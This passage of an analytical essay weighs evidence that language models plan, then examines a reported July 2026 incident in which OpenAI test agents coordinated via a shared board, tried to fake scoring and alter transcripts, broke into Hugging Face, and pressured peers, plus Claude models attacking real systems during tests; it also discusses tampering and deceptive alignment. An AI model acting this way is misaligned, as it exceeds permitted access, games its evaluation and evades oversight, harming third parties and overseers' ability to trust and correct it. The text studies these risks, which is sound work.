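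The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph. Text the model wrote from a blank start scored 0.20, and text it wrote after seeing the real paragraph's first five word-fragments scored 0.50. The activity at the break therefore predicted the paragraph about as well as its first few words did. It gave a good idea of the subject but not of the details. The translator's text was in at least a related field 76% of the time, but it matched facts in moderate detail only 3% of the time. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the activity just before the model began writing, they got little beyond the general subject.

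They also looked at when the information appears, using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics. Just before the break, the model's activity contained almost no information about the second topic. At the break itself, similarity to the second paragraph jumped from 0.12 to 0.48. The model seems to start representing a paragraph's content only when it is about to begin that paragraph.

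Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of readable information about future text, and acknowledge that they haven't established how much the model relies on that information. By that definition, the model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 would be planning too. Their results are better evidence of how far ahead a model's activity predicts its text than of planning, and in these fairly small models it doesn't predict very far ahead.

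### Choosing words and pursuing objectives

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the rhyme result as evidence against the view that a next-word predictor can look only one word ahead. That seems right, and prediction training seems to be enough to produce the ability to look further. Most of the models in these experiments had also been trained to follow instructions, but Hanna and Ameisen tested base versions of Qwen-3 without that training, and these were slightly better at choosing "an". Maar and colleagues found the same signs of planning in base models, though they were usually weaker.

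This makes the line between prediction and planning less sharp than critics of the argument sometimes suggest. During training, a model estimates what a human author wrote next, and an author who wrote "an" probably already had "accountant" in mind. When the trained model writes its own text, the same network, unchanged, uses its estimate of an author's plan to choose the words.

A model can meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning without comparing alternatives, so latent planning is still less than planning in the full sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to doing so. It had "rabbit" and "habit" active together, and suppressing one brought out the other, much as one route replaced another in the Sokoban network. But no one has shown that it works out what line each word would need and picks the better option.

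Language models therefore give some support to the location step, over short distances, but less to the step about generality. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and think that models learn to plan one common task at a time. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme did little when the same model answered questions. If intelligence required a single general planner, you might expect to see the same mechanism across these tasks. Such a planner could still exist in larger models, or be used in harder tasks that these small models can't do.

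These experiments also don't support the objectives step, because "rabbit" is a target for only one line of verse. A model that planned to deceive its users would need to represent a goal involving those users and pursue it across many sentences, and none of these studies tested for that. Except for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested in this way on a single couplet, the models are also much smaller than the leading ones. The increase in planning with model size therefore matters more than the low level of planning the researchers found.

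Training on existing text may even discourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", and the model can then predict the noun without difficulty. It is penalised slightly for the wrong word but never has to continue from it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from whatever it has just written.

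## Language models as mere predictors, and the case against near-term risk

Small language models look only a few words ahead, which might seem to support a reassuring argument:

1. Predicting isn't planning.
2. Today's AI systems are predictors, and fairly narrow ones.
3. An AI could cause a catastrophe only by planning.
4. So a catastrophe caused by AI isn't near.

The argument is against the step about timing. You can accept the argument and still believe that general intelligence requires a planner, if you think nobody has built one yet. Few sceptics would accept every premise, and the best versions each depend on a different one.

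### LeCun's missing planner

In a talk in Paris in July 2026, Yann LeCun said that language models are useful and handle strings of symbols well, but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argued that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models.

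LeCun argued earlier that errors accumulate. Suppose each word-fragment a model writes has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and the model can't fix the error later. An answer of n fragments is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that gives 37% for 1,000 fragments and about 0.005% for 10,000, so a model could almost never carry out a long plan correctly. But models trained to reason at length often do correct themselves, abandoning a mistaken approach partway through and trying another.

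LeCun set out an alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. When his proposed system plans, it works roughly like this:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states, with lower scores being better.
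5. The actor adjusts the sequence to reduce the total cost, carries out the first action and starts again.

That is a planning agent by design. If LeCun is right about language models, dangerous planners are further off than they look. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that human-level intelligence needs planning, and he has raised a reported $1 billion to build systems with the world models that such planning needs.

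LeCun thinks people could control such a system, mainly because of its cost module. Part of the module would be hard-wired, so training couldn't alter it, and designers could add guardrails such as a large penalty for injuring someone. The system could act only by searching for actions that score well under the module, whereas training a language model just makes bad answers less likely. He also argues that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species and doesn't come with intelligence.

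The hard-wired cost is a real advantage because it would mostly avoid the problem that a trained system may not adopt its reward as its goal, although another part of LeCun's cost module does learn. But somebody still has to write guardrails that capture what they intend, which is as hard here as it was for the cancer plan. The point about dominance doesn't answer the usual worry, because instrumental convergence doesn't require an urge to dominate.

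### Stacking blocks

For several years the best evidence that language models can't plan came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group tests models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. The hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, and a simple program can check whether a proposed plan works.

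In 2023 the group found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced a working plan for an average of about 12% of problems across several puzzles of this kind. They also made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but gives the actions unrelated names like "attack" and "feast". A conventional planning program solves the renamed puzzles just as easily. In 2024 the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the original puzzles, but none solved even 5% of the renamed ones. This suggested that the models were relying heavily on similar examples in their training text.

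Later that year, the group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the original puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but only about 24% of a harder set that needed 20 to 40 steps. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models problems based on an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Renaming everything still lowered the models' scores, but by less than it had for earlier models.

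The old scores described the old models fairly, but they no longer support the claim that language models can't plan. The effect of renaming shows that some of the skill still depends on familiar words. Kambhampati has also argued that a language model can help with planning if a separate program checks its proposals and reports the errors. He meant this as a comment on the model's limits, but the model and the checker together would be a planner, so those limits hardly affect the argument about risk.

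### How a predictor becomes a planner

Training a network to predict doesn't determine the method it learns. Although predicting is by definition not planning, some language models learn to choose a word before they reach its place in the text.

The models people use in 2026 have also had much more than training in prediction. The simplest addition is written-out reasoning. Each word a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so it can use the text as scratch paper. Suppose someone asks it to keep a bin of grain dry and supplies the week's forecast. It might write that running the fans tonight would blow damp air into the bin, that waiting until Thursday would use drier air at some risk of spoilage, and that Thursday looks better. Each sentence is a continuation the model rates as likely, and together they contain two courses of action, their predicted consequences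 and a comparison between them.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer, so the reasoning may sometimes only imitate a person planning. But o1-preview's scores on the renamed puzzles are hard to explain if its reasoning does nothing.

Reinforcement learning then makes useful reasoning more common. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program gives each attempt x a reward R(x). In a simple version, training changes the model's numbers in proportion to the average of

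(R(x) − b) × ∇ log s(x)

Here s(x) is the probability the model gives to the attempt x, ∇ log s(x) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and b is the average reward. Training makes attempts that beat the average reward more likely and the rest less likely. Ordinary prediction training also follows ∇ log s(x), but there x is a text from the training data and there is no reward.

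An invented example shows how training can favour planning. A model answers immediately in 90% of its attempts and is right in 20% of those. In the other 10%, it compares two plans first and is right 60% of the time. If each round of training only makes the model copy its successful attempts, the share of attempts in which it compares plans rises from 10% to 25%, then to 50%, 75% and 90%, even if nobody programmed the comparison or knew that it helps.

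The last addition is a program that lets the model act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses such programs in its tests, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A typical one works like this:

1. The program gives the model a task and a list of commands it can use.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a command.
3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text.
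4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next command.
5. The cycle continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

If one of the commands switches on the fans, the grain example now has a planning agent. Its world model is in the network, its objective is in the user's instructions and its plan is in the text. The network's weights don't change while the agent works.

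*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives some idea of how much written reasoning contributes. The paper estimates that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can't write out its reasoning, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. With written reasoning and tools, it reportedly manages software tasks that take a person about a working week. That is around a hundred times as long, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are different.

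Most of the planning in such a system may therefore be in text that people can read, which makes it easier to monitor. But the unwritten part is growing too. The same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028, and Astra has probably done so already.

### From two hours to a working week

METR measures a model by its *time horizon*. It times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%.

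| Model | Date of figure | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

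On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with a new task set that includes much longer tasks. A news story made the figure for Astra public, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats it along with a doubling time of 3.6 months. That doubling time is consistent with the table, since going from GPT-5's figure to 40 hours took just over four doublings in 15 months.

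A long time horizon is fairly good evidence of planning, because METR doesn't count work that anyone could split into independent pieces, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems, as one long task. A typical long task is more like repairing a complex program, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Herbert Roitblat objects to inferences of this kind in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), because you can't tell how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. A system might pass a test by a general method or by one that works only on that test. This is correct, and it's why the studies of networks' internal activity matter. In principle, a model could repair a program by reacting to each error message without looking ahead.

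Roitblat also argues that people do the hard part of every problem that AI solves, because they choose the problem, the network's design and its training data, while the machine only adjusts numbers. He concludes that such models can't be autonomous or escape control. But his argument describes how a model is trained. Once trained, a model can spend hours debugging without a person choosing its steps.

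Roitblat's best example is the problem of covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement, but someone who notices that each domino covers one square of each colour can see at once that it's impossible, because the missing corners were the same colour. He thought current models could repeat such insights but couldn't find new ones. But Claude's proposal of a chain of theta lifts for the Riemann hypothesis looks very much like a new insight.

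Sceptics have a better case when they ask how far METR's results apply to other work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than 2-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but every model in the table already had a time horizon above 30 minutes.

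*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. Estimates based on METR's results put the length of jobs that models complete 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks are less messy than real jobs because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and don't require knowledge of a particular company.

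The models also do poorly where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor judgement is a serious weakness in a system that has to run a long project without supervision, but it affects the quality of the models' plans and doesn't show that they aren't planning.

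### Where a general goal could come from

Jebari and Lundborg (2020) make a different sceptical argument in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*. They accept that an AI may be brilliant at its job but deny that it could start to want anything else. Their argument rests on the philosophical distinction between beliefs and desires. You can correct a belief about whether it's raining by looking out of the window. But looking out of the window can't make you want rain unless you already want something that rain would help with.

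New desires therefore come from old ones. A hungry rabbit that sees lettuce wants to eat it. Jebari and Lundborg call hunger a *productive* desire because it can direct behaviour in many different situations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, has an unproductive desire for a winning position. That desire can lead it to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to want to find more opponents or make paper clips. An unproductive desire can't give rise to a more productive one, so a specialised AI stays specialised however intelligent it becomes.

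Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could deliberately build a general agent. They also accept that evolution produced animals with general desires, but they count natural selection as an outside influence.

Richard Ngo's *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* points out that training is an outside influence too. A network that learns StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up trying to win, because training has changed its weights. If desires could come only from other desires, it could never have acquired the first one. Whether general desires "emerge spontaneously" then depends on whether you count the training algorithm as part of the agent, and that choice doesn't affect what the finished system does.

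Whether a productive desire emerges spontaneously matters less with language models, because a user can supply one by typing any goal that fits into a sentence. The model has also learned from the writing of people who pursued all sorts of goals.

Milton Mueller, a specialist in internet governance, rejects the idea of a general AI with goals of its own. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls AGI an illusion that distracts governments from regulating particular uses of AI. He objects partly that people project human motives, such as self-preservation, onto machines. People often do this, but Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't depend on it. The definition requires only that treating a system as a planner predicts what it does.

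A survey by Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, further supports the sceptics. It finds that current systems mostly respond to prompts, depend on outside instructions and don't keep stable goals from one interaction to the next. What memory they have is largely stored outside the model. If so, the objectives step still fails for most of them. But an agent that works on one task for a long time has to keep the same objective throughout, so the difference between a task objective and a lasting one shrinks as tasks get longer.

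### Are short-term goals enough?

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expected AI to become extremely capable, but argued that systems with short-term goals would be enough for most purposes. People could use such systems to write code or find security holes, and make the long-term decisions themselves. They thought an AI with long-term goals would have little advantage over people with these tools, because the distant future is too hard to predict.

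More intelligence might help little where small errors grow quickly, as they do in forecasting the monsoon. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold increase in error takes about ten doublings. Barak and Edelman thought business and politics were similar. They also cited Swedish data in which the chief executives of large companies scored only moderately above average on tests of cognitive ability, which suggests that running a company doesn't reward extreme intelligence.

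One commenter replied that chaos doesn't make everything unpredictable. Economies and technology have grown for a very long time without settling into random fluctuation, so an AI could plan to accumulate money and inventions without forecasting events in detail. Critics also doubted that the Swedish data showed much, since test scores may miss the abilities that make a good executive, and companies pay a lot for those abilities.

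Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with parts of the essay but thought it overlooked that training, even on short tasks, might produce long-term goals that developers didn't want.

Christiano's first example is an AI that writes software for a business. The owner could reward it for decisions that look sensible to a reviewer, or run the code and reward good results. Running the code usually works better, but it also rewards the AI for hiding faults, altering logs or faking messages from users, if it can do so without being caught. His "wild" guess was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem with the methods of the time.

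If the owner discovers the tampering months later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI might become honest, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover. In the second case, training has taught it to care about the distant future. Christiano imagined that 5% of AIs have long-term goals and 95% have short-term goals, and that those with short-term goals keep tampering when they get the chance. If developers catch and remove 99% of the AIs with short-term goals and none of those with long-term goals, the AIs with long-term goals make up 84% of those that remain.

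The other possibility is *deceptive alignment*. An AI that acquired almost any long-term goal during training would have a reason to behave well, because training would change the goal if the AI behaved badly. Many long-term goals would therefore produce good scores, but only a narrow range of short-term goals would. Christiano put a 25% chance on this becoming a serious problem that arrives soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

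Edelman found this plausible but speculative. He pointed out that it would have to happen very consistently to refute the essay, since people need only some powerful AIs with short-term goals. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help, but said people might still be unable to tell which AIs had short-term goals.

Short training tasks alone offer little protection. In a separate exchange with Ngo, Christiano asked whether we should expect a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes to fail at 1,000. He asked the same about goals and considered both questions open. Barak and Edelman's case is therefore stronger as an argument about what people need to build than as a forecast of what training will produce.

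### Harm without a plot

The premise that catastrophe requires a planning AI is false if "catastrophe" includes misuse, because a person can do the planning. A terrorist could use a predictor's answers about pathogens to plan an attack, just as farmers used the monsoon forecasts to make their plans. The premise is plausible only if "catastrophe" means people losing control to AI.

Christiano thinks people could lose their influence over the future without any AI plotting to take over. Goals that you can measure, such as revenue or reported crime, are easier to pursue than goals you can't, such as a company's real value to its customers or people's safety. AI trained by trial and error would widen this difference, because developers can score it only on what they can measure. Organisations that pursue measurable goals would grow at the expense of the others, and people would gradually have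 less influence over how society develops.

Ngo objected that pursuing a bad measure backfires. For example, a company that chases revenue growth at any cost may go bankrupt. He also thought that powerful narrow AI would improve people's ability to steer the future, and that Christiano needed to show why the harm would outweigh this benefit.

The exchange leaves the sceptic's premise partly intact. Christiano said he was making no claim about whether these systems would be narrow or agentic, and that if every system that steers the future counts as an agent, he was talking about agents. He didn't think Facebook's news feed meaningfully steered the world towards political polarisation, any more than a toaster steers it towards toast. So losing control does seem to need something that chooses actions for their long-term effects, but many companies and their AIs could do that choosing between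 them, without any of them planning a takeover.

### Low risk for the moment

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a middle position between people who expect superintelligence to transform society and people who would leave things as they are. Their position doesn't depend on language models being mere predictors. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's November results fit this, and Newsroom America reports that Kapoor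 wasn't surprised by them.

METR's judgements about risk also depend on what the models can't yet do. In June, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers could rely only on Anthropic's internal report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling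 out misalignment".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

These reviews support the sceptics' conclusion about mid-2026, but not for the reason sceptics usually give. They also suggest that the conclusion will hold only for a limited time. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, from one working week to ten. Naam's figures suggest that models would take longer to reach ten weeks on real jobs, and their judgement may improve more slowly still.

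## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. No person had told them to. The attack took several days, and the agents wrote out much of their reasoning, which left unusually detailed evidence of how they planned and what they were trying to achieve. This evidence makes the attack a good test of the location, objectives and timing steps.

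OpenAI and METR each published an account of the attack on 26 August. OpenAI's is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI.

### From an impossible task to an attack

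The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the intended weakness can't yield the flag in about 30–40% of tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

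OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. On 8 July, some that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. Within hours, agents using it had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, but some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read theirs and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness.

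The agents therefore spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to swap the target software for an easier version, and others tried to alter their transcripts or interfere with the scoring. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which according to OpenAI didn't improve their scores.

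METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
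| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them. These figures are approximate because METR's staff had no time to check them in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, and about 5% of the attacking agents had also run on it. Nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

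OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum post of the report, objected that this made the report much less independent than it sounded. METR says in the report that the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

### Plans several steps long

One agent came to coordinate much of the work. It had already seen its flag and thought this would disqualify it, so it needed a way to fake a legitimate solution and hide what it had seen. It considered several approaches and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

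An agent called 49903 had suggested that agents about to finish could leave behind a small program to report on the scorer after they stopped running. As its own run was ending, it also considered tampering with the scoring. It was over 90% confident that it already had the right flag, so it estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases but might carry a more than 20% risk of failing the task. It decided against tampering and deleted the program.

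This is planning in the full sense, because the agent predicted the consequences of two courses of action and compared them. Written reasoning can be misleading, but the group's actions also point to planning. For example, agents built easier versions of the target software, stored them where they hoped the system would pick them up, and then recruited volunteers to crash their own targets to check whether the system had done so. The early steps make sense only as preparation for the last one.

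Many of the plans were poor. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, and hoped to find something useful there. Their largest mistake was believing that the scorer read their transcripts. If it had, their efforts would have been much more sensible.

The case therefore supports the location step if "the system" includes the text in which the agents reasoned. It doesn't show how much of the planning happened inside the network, because the investigators read transcripts and didn't examine the model's internal activity.

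### An aim that no person gave them

The instructions said to use only the intended weakness, so attacking Hugging Face wasn't part of the task. Most agents seem to have decided to attack it because of the objective they already had. They thought they had to fool the scorer to pass, and to fool it they had to know how it worked, which they hoped Hugging Face's private data would show. Levine describes the attack as a goal that another AI agent supplied, which is true of some agents. But of the 100 agents in METR's sample, only 25 gave an assignment as a reason, while almost all connected the attack with the scorer.

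The coordinating agent's behaviour fits this explanation. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems also ran the target software, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. But the evidence is weak, because the transcript ends soon afterwards and the agent may have run out of time.

Agents also persuaded one another. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because the user had asked it to attack the target software, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, so the agents may have mistaken messages on the board for legitimate instructions.

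Some agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". The agent that had found the credentials vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set, on the grounds that this would manipulate a real person. Copies of the same model could therefore disagree about how far to go.

### Did the objective outlast the task?

The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing time left. The newcomer became the coordinator, so the project could continue after the first agent stopped.

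Some agents also endangered or ended their own runs to get information for others, which implies that they gave some weight to the others' success. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The experiment would reduce the agent's own expected passes by 0.02 and increase the others' by 3 in total. An agent that counted only its own result would have no reason to run it, but one that counted everyone's results equally would.

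Many volunteers thought they had little chance of passing anyway. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one wrote. They therefore had little to lose by helping, but that doesn't explain why they helped. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists this altruism in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* among the things she had been wrong about before the incident.

But the agents were mostly helping one another pass the same evaluation. No published transcript shows an agent taking its own objective into a new task. Instrumental convergence would usually lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but these agents sometimes accepted it because others could continue the work. The lasting aim belonged to the group, much as several models together carry out one strategy in Carlsmith's imagined company.

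Training also gave the model tendencies that any new copy would share. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, it erased an earlier message board without understanding its importance. New agents created another within days. They had the same tendency to look for other agents and cooperate with them, so they didn't need to remember the old board. Such a tendency can cause the same trouble repeatedly even if no agent keeps an objective between runs.

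There is least evidence about the period when a lasting objective might have been easiest to see. METR's investigation covered events up to 13 July, but agents went on to break into OpenAI's own research systems, which the company didn't detect until 19 July. METR found that a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted some of the first group's methods, but it didn't investigate what the later group was trying to do.

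### LeCun's explanation and Bengio's

Yann LeCun, who thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, blames the people who ran the test. He told *Fortune* in October that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do", that the sandboxes, the isolated computers in which the agents should have stayed, were badly designed, and that the incidents were "totally preventable" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

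Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, looks for the cause in training. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), published in September, Bengio writes that agents had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified", and explains how this could happen:

1. A model first learns to imitate human writing. People wrote those texts while pursuing goals, so the patterns that the model learns carry some of those goals with them.
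2. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasoning that reaches correct answers, completing tasks with tools or other people, and behaviour that human raters would approve of.
3. When training ends, the model behaves as if the rewards were still coming. It searches, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve what training rewarded. Larger models that have trained for longer search better.
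4. Some of the resulting goals are vague or implicit. For example, a model trained to please raters may learn to flatter them or keep them in the dark, because either can earn approval.
5. Instrumental convergence adds goals that nobody asked for, such as staying in operation. The human texts that the model imitated may strengthen this tendency.
6. When several agents have overlapping goals, each has a reason to communicate and cooperate with the others.

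Bengio's explanation doesn't require AI to be conscious. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand, as people do when they say that a plant seeks sunlight. If the explanation is right, misbehaviour could become more severe as AI gets more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models, as Bengio proposes to do with Scientist AI.

Whether LeCun is right depends on what "asked" means. The agents weren't following their written instructions, and many noted that Hugging Face was out of scope. If "asked" means what the evaluation seemed to reward, LeCun is much closer to the truth, but then his explanation hardly differs from Bengio's. A commenter on Cotra's essay similarly suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task.

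LeCun has a good case that the attack was preventable. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, better isolation would have stopped the agents whatever they were aiming at, so we can't tell from this where the aim came from.

OpenAI's findings about training support Bengio's view. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and sent one another unauthorised messages. Training then rewarded some of the probing.

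Bengio's account of cooperation fits less well. An agent interested only in its own reward would be expected to let others take the risks, but METR saw no such free-riding. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messaging began as a habit from training on tasks where agents are supposed to work together. That explains the unselfish help better than calculated cooperation does. Imitation of people may also have contributed, since agents pressured one another in very human ways, appealing to fairness and the need to keep promises.

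### Running the agents again

Transcripts can't show which explanation is right, because the agents would be expected to write about passing under either one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called in July for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question about training, and METR couldn't experiment on the main model because OpenAI had locked it away.

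With access, researchers could restart agents partway through the attack and change one thing at a time:

- Tell an agent that it has already passed. If it stops, the attack probably served its score.
- Offer full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If agents take the offer, the evaluation's demands were a large part of the cause.
- Give an agent an unrelated task while the message board is still available. If it returns to the old project without a new request, that would be evidence of a lasting objective.
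- Train another copy without rewarding cheating or out-of-bounds probing. Bengio's explanation predicts fewer attacks from this copy even with the same sandboxes and instructions.

OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this could happen over 100 times less often under the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. Those instructions and software therefore matter a great deal, as LeCun would expect, but the test doesn't show why the model attacks without them.

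Anthropic did rerun its own models for a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

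In July, Anthropic had described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that everything was simulated. Anthropic withdrew this interpretation after it edited the transcripts to vary the evidence that the systems were real and let the models continue. Clearer evidence made Mythos 5 more willing to admit possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

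Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but had assumed the attack was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that the attack wasn't allowed, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased Claude model had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, did coordinate and did try to conceal things. METR found faked command results in about 7% of their transcripts, mostly small tests of ways to fool the scorer. Attempts to deceive people were rare, but no agent tried to alert anyone.

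Anthropic's results suggest that LeCun's explanation fits Opus 4.7 fairly well but Mythos 5 badly. Opus 4.7 did roughly what it took its task to be and responded when the task became clearer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that a leaky sandbox can't explain, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

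### Which kind of planning agent?

OpenAI's agents clearly meet the weakest definition of a planning agent, a system that acts as if it pursues goals, because they kept working towards a passing score for days despite repeated obstacles. If their written reasoning counts as part of the system, they also meet the stronger definition, which requires a system to compare possible actions by their predicted results. The evidence doesn't show that they meet the strongest definition, which requires a system to have its own objectives and carry them from task to task.

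The timing step is therefore half established. Planning agents exist now, since these agents carried out their plans rather than only describing them, as a predictor might. But the step also requires agents to plan towards lasting objectives, and nobody has shown that these did.

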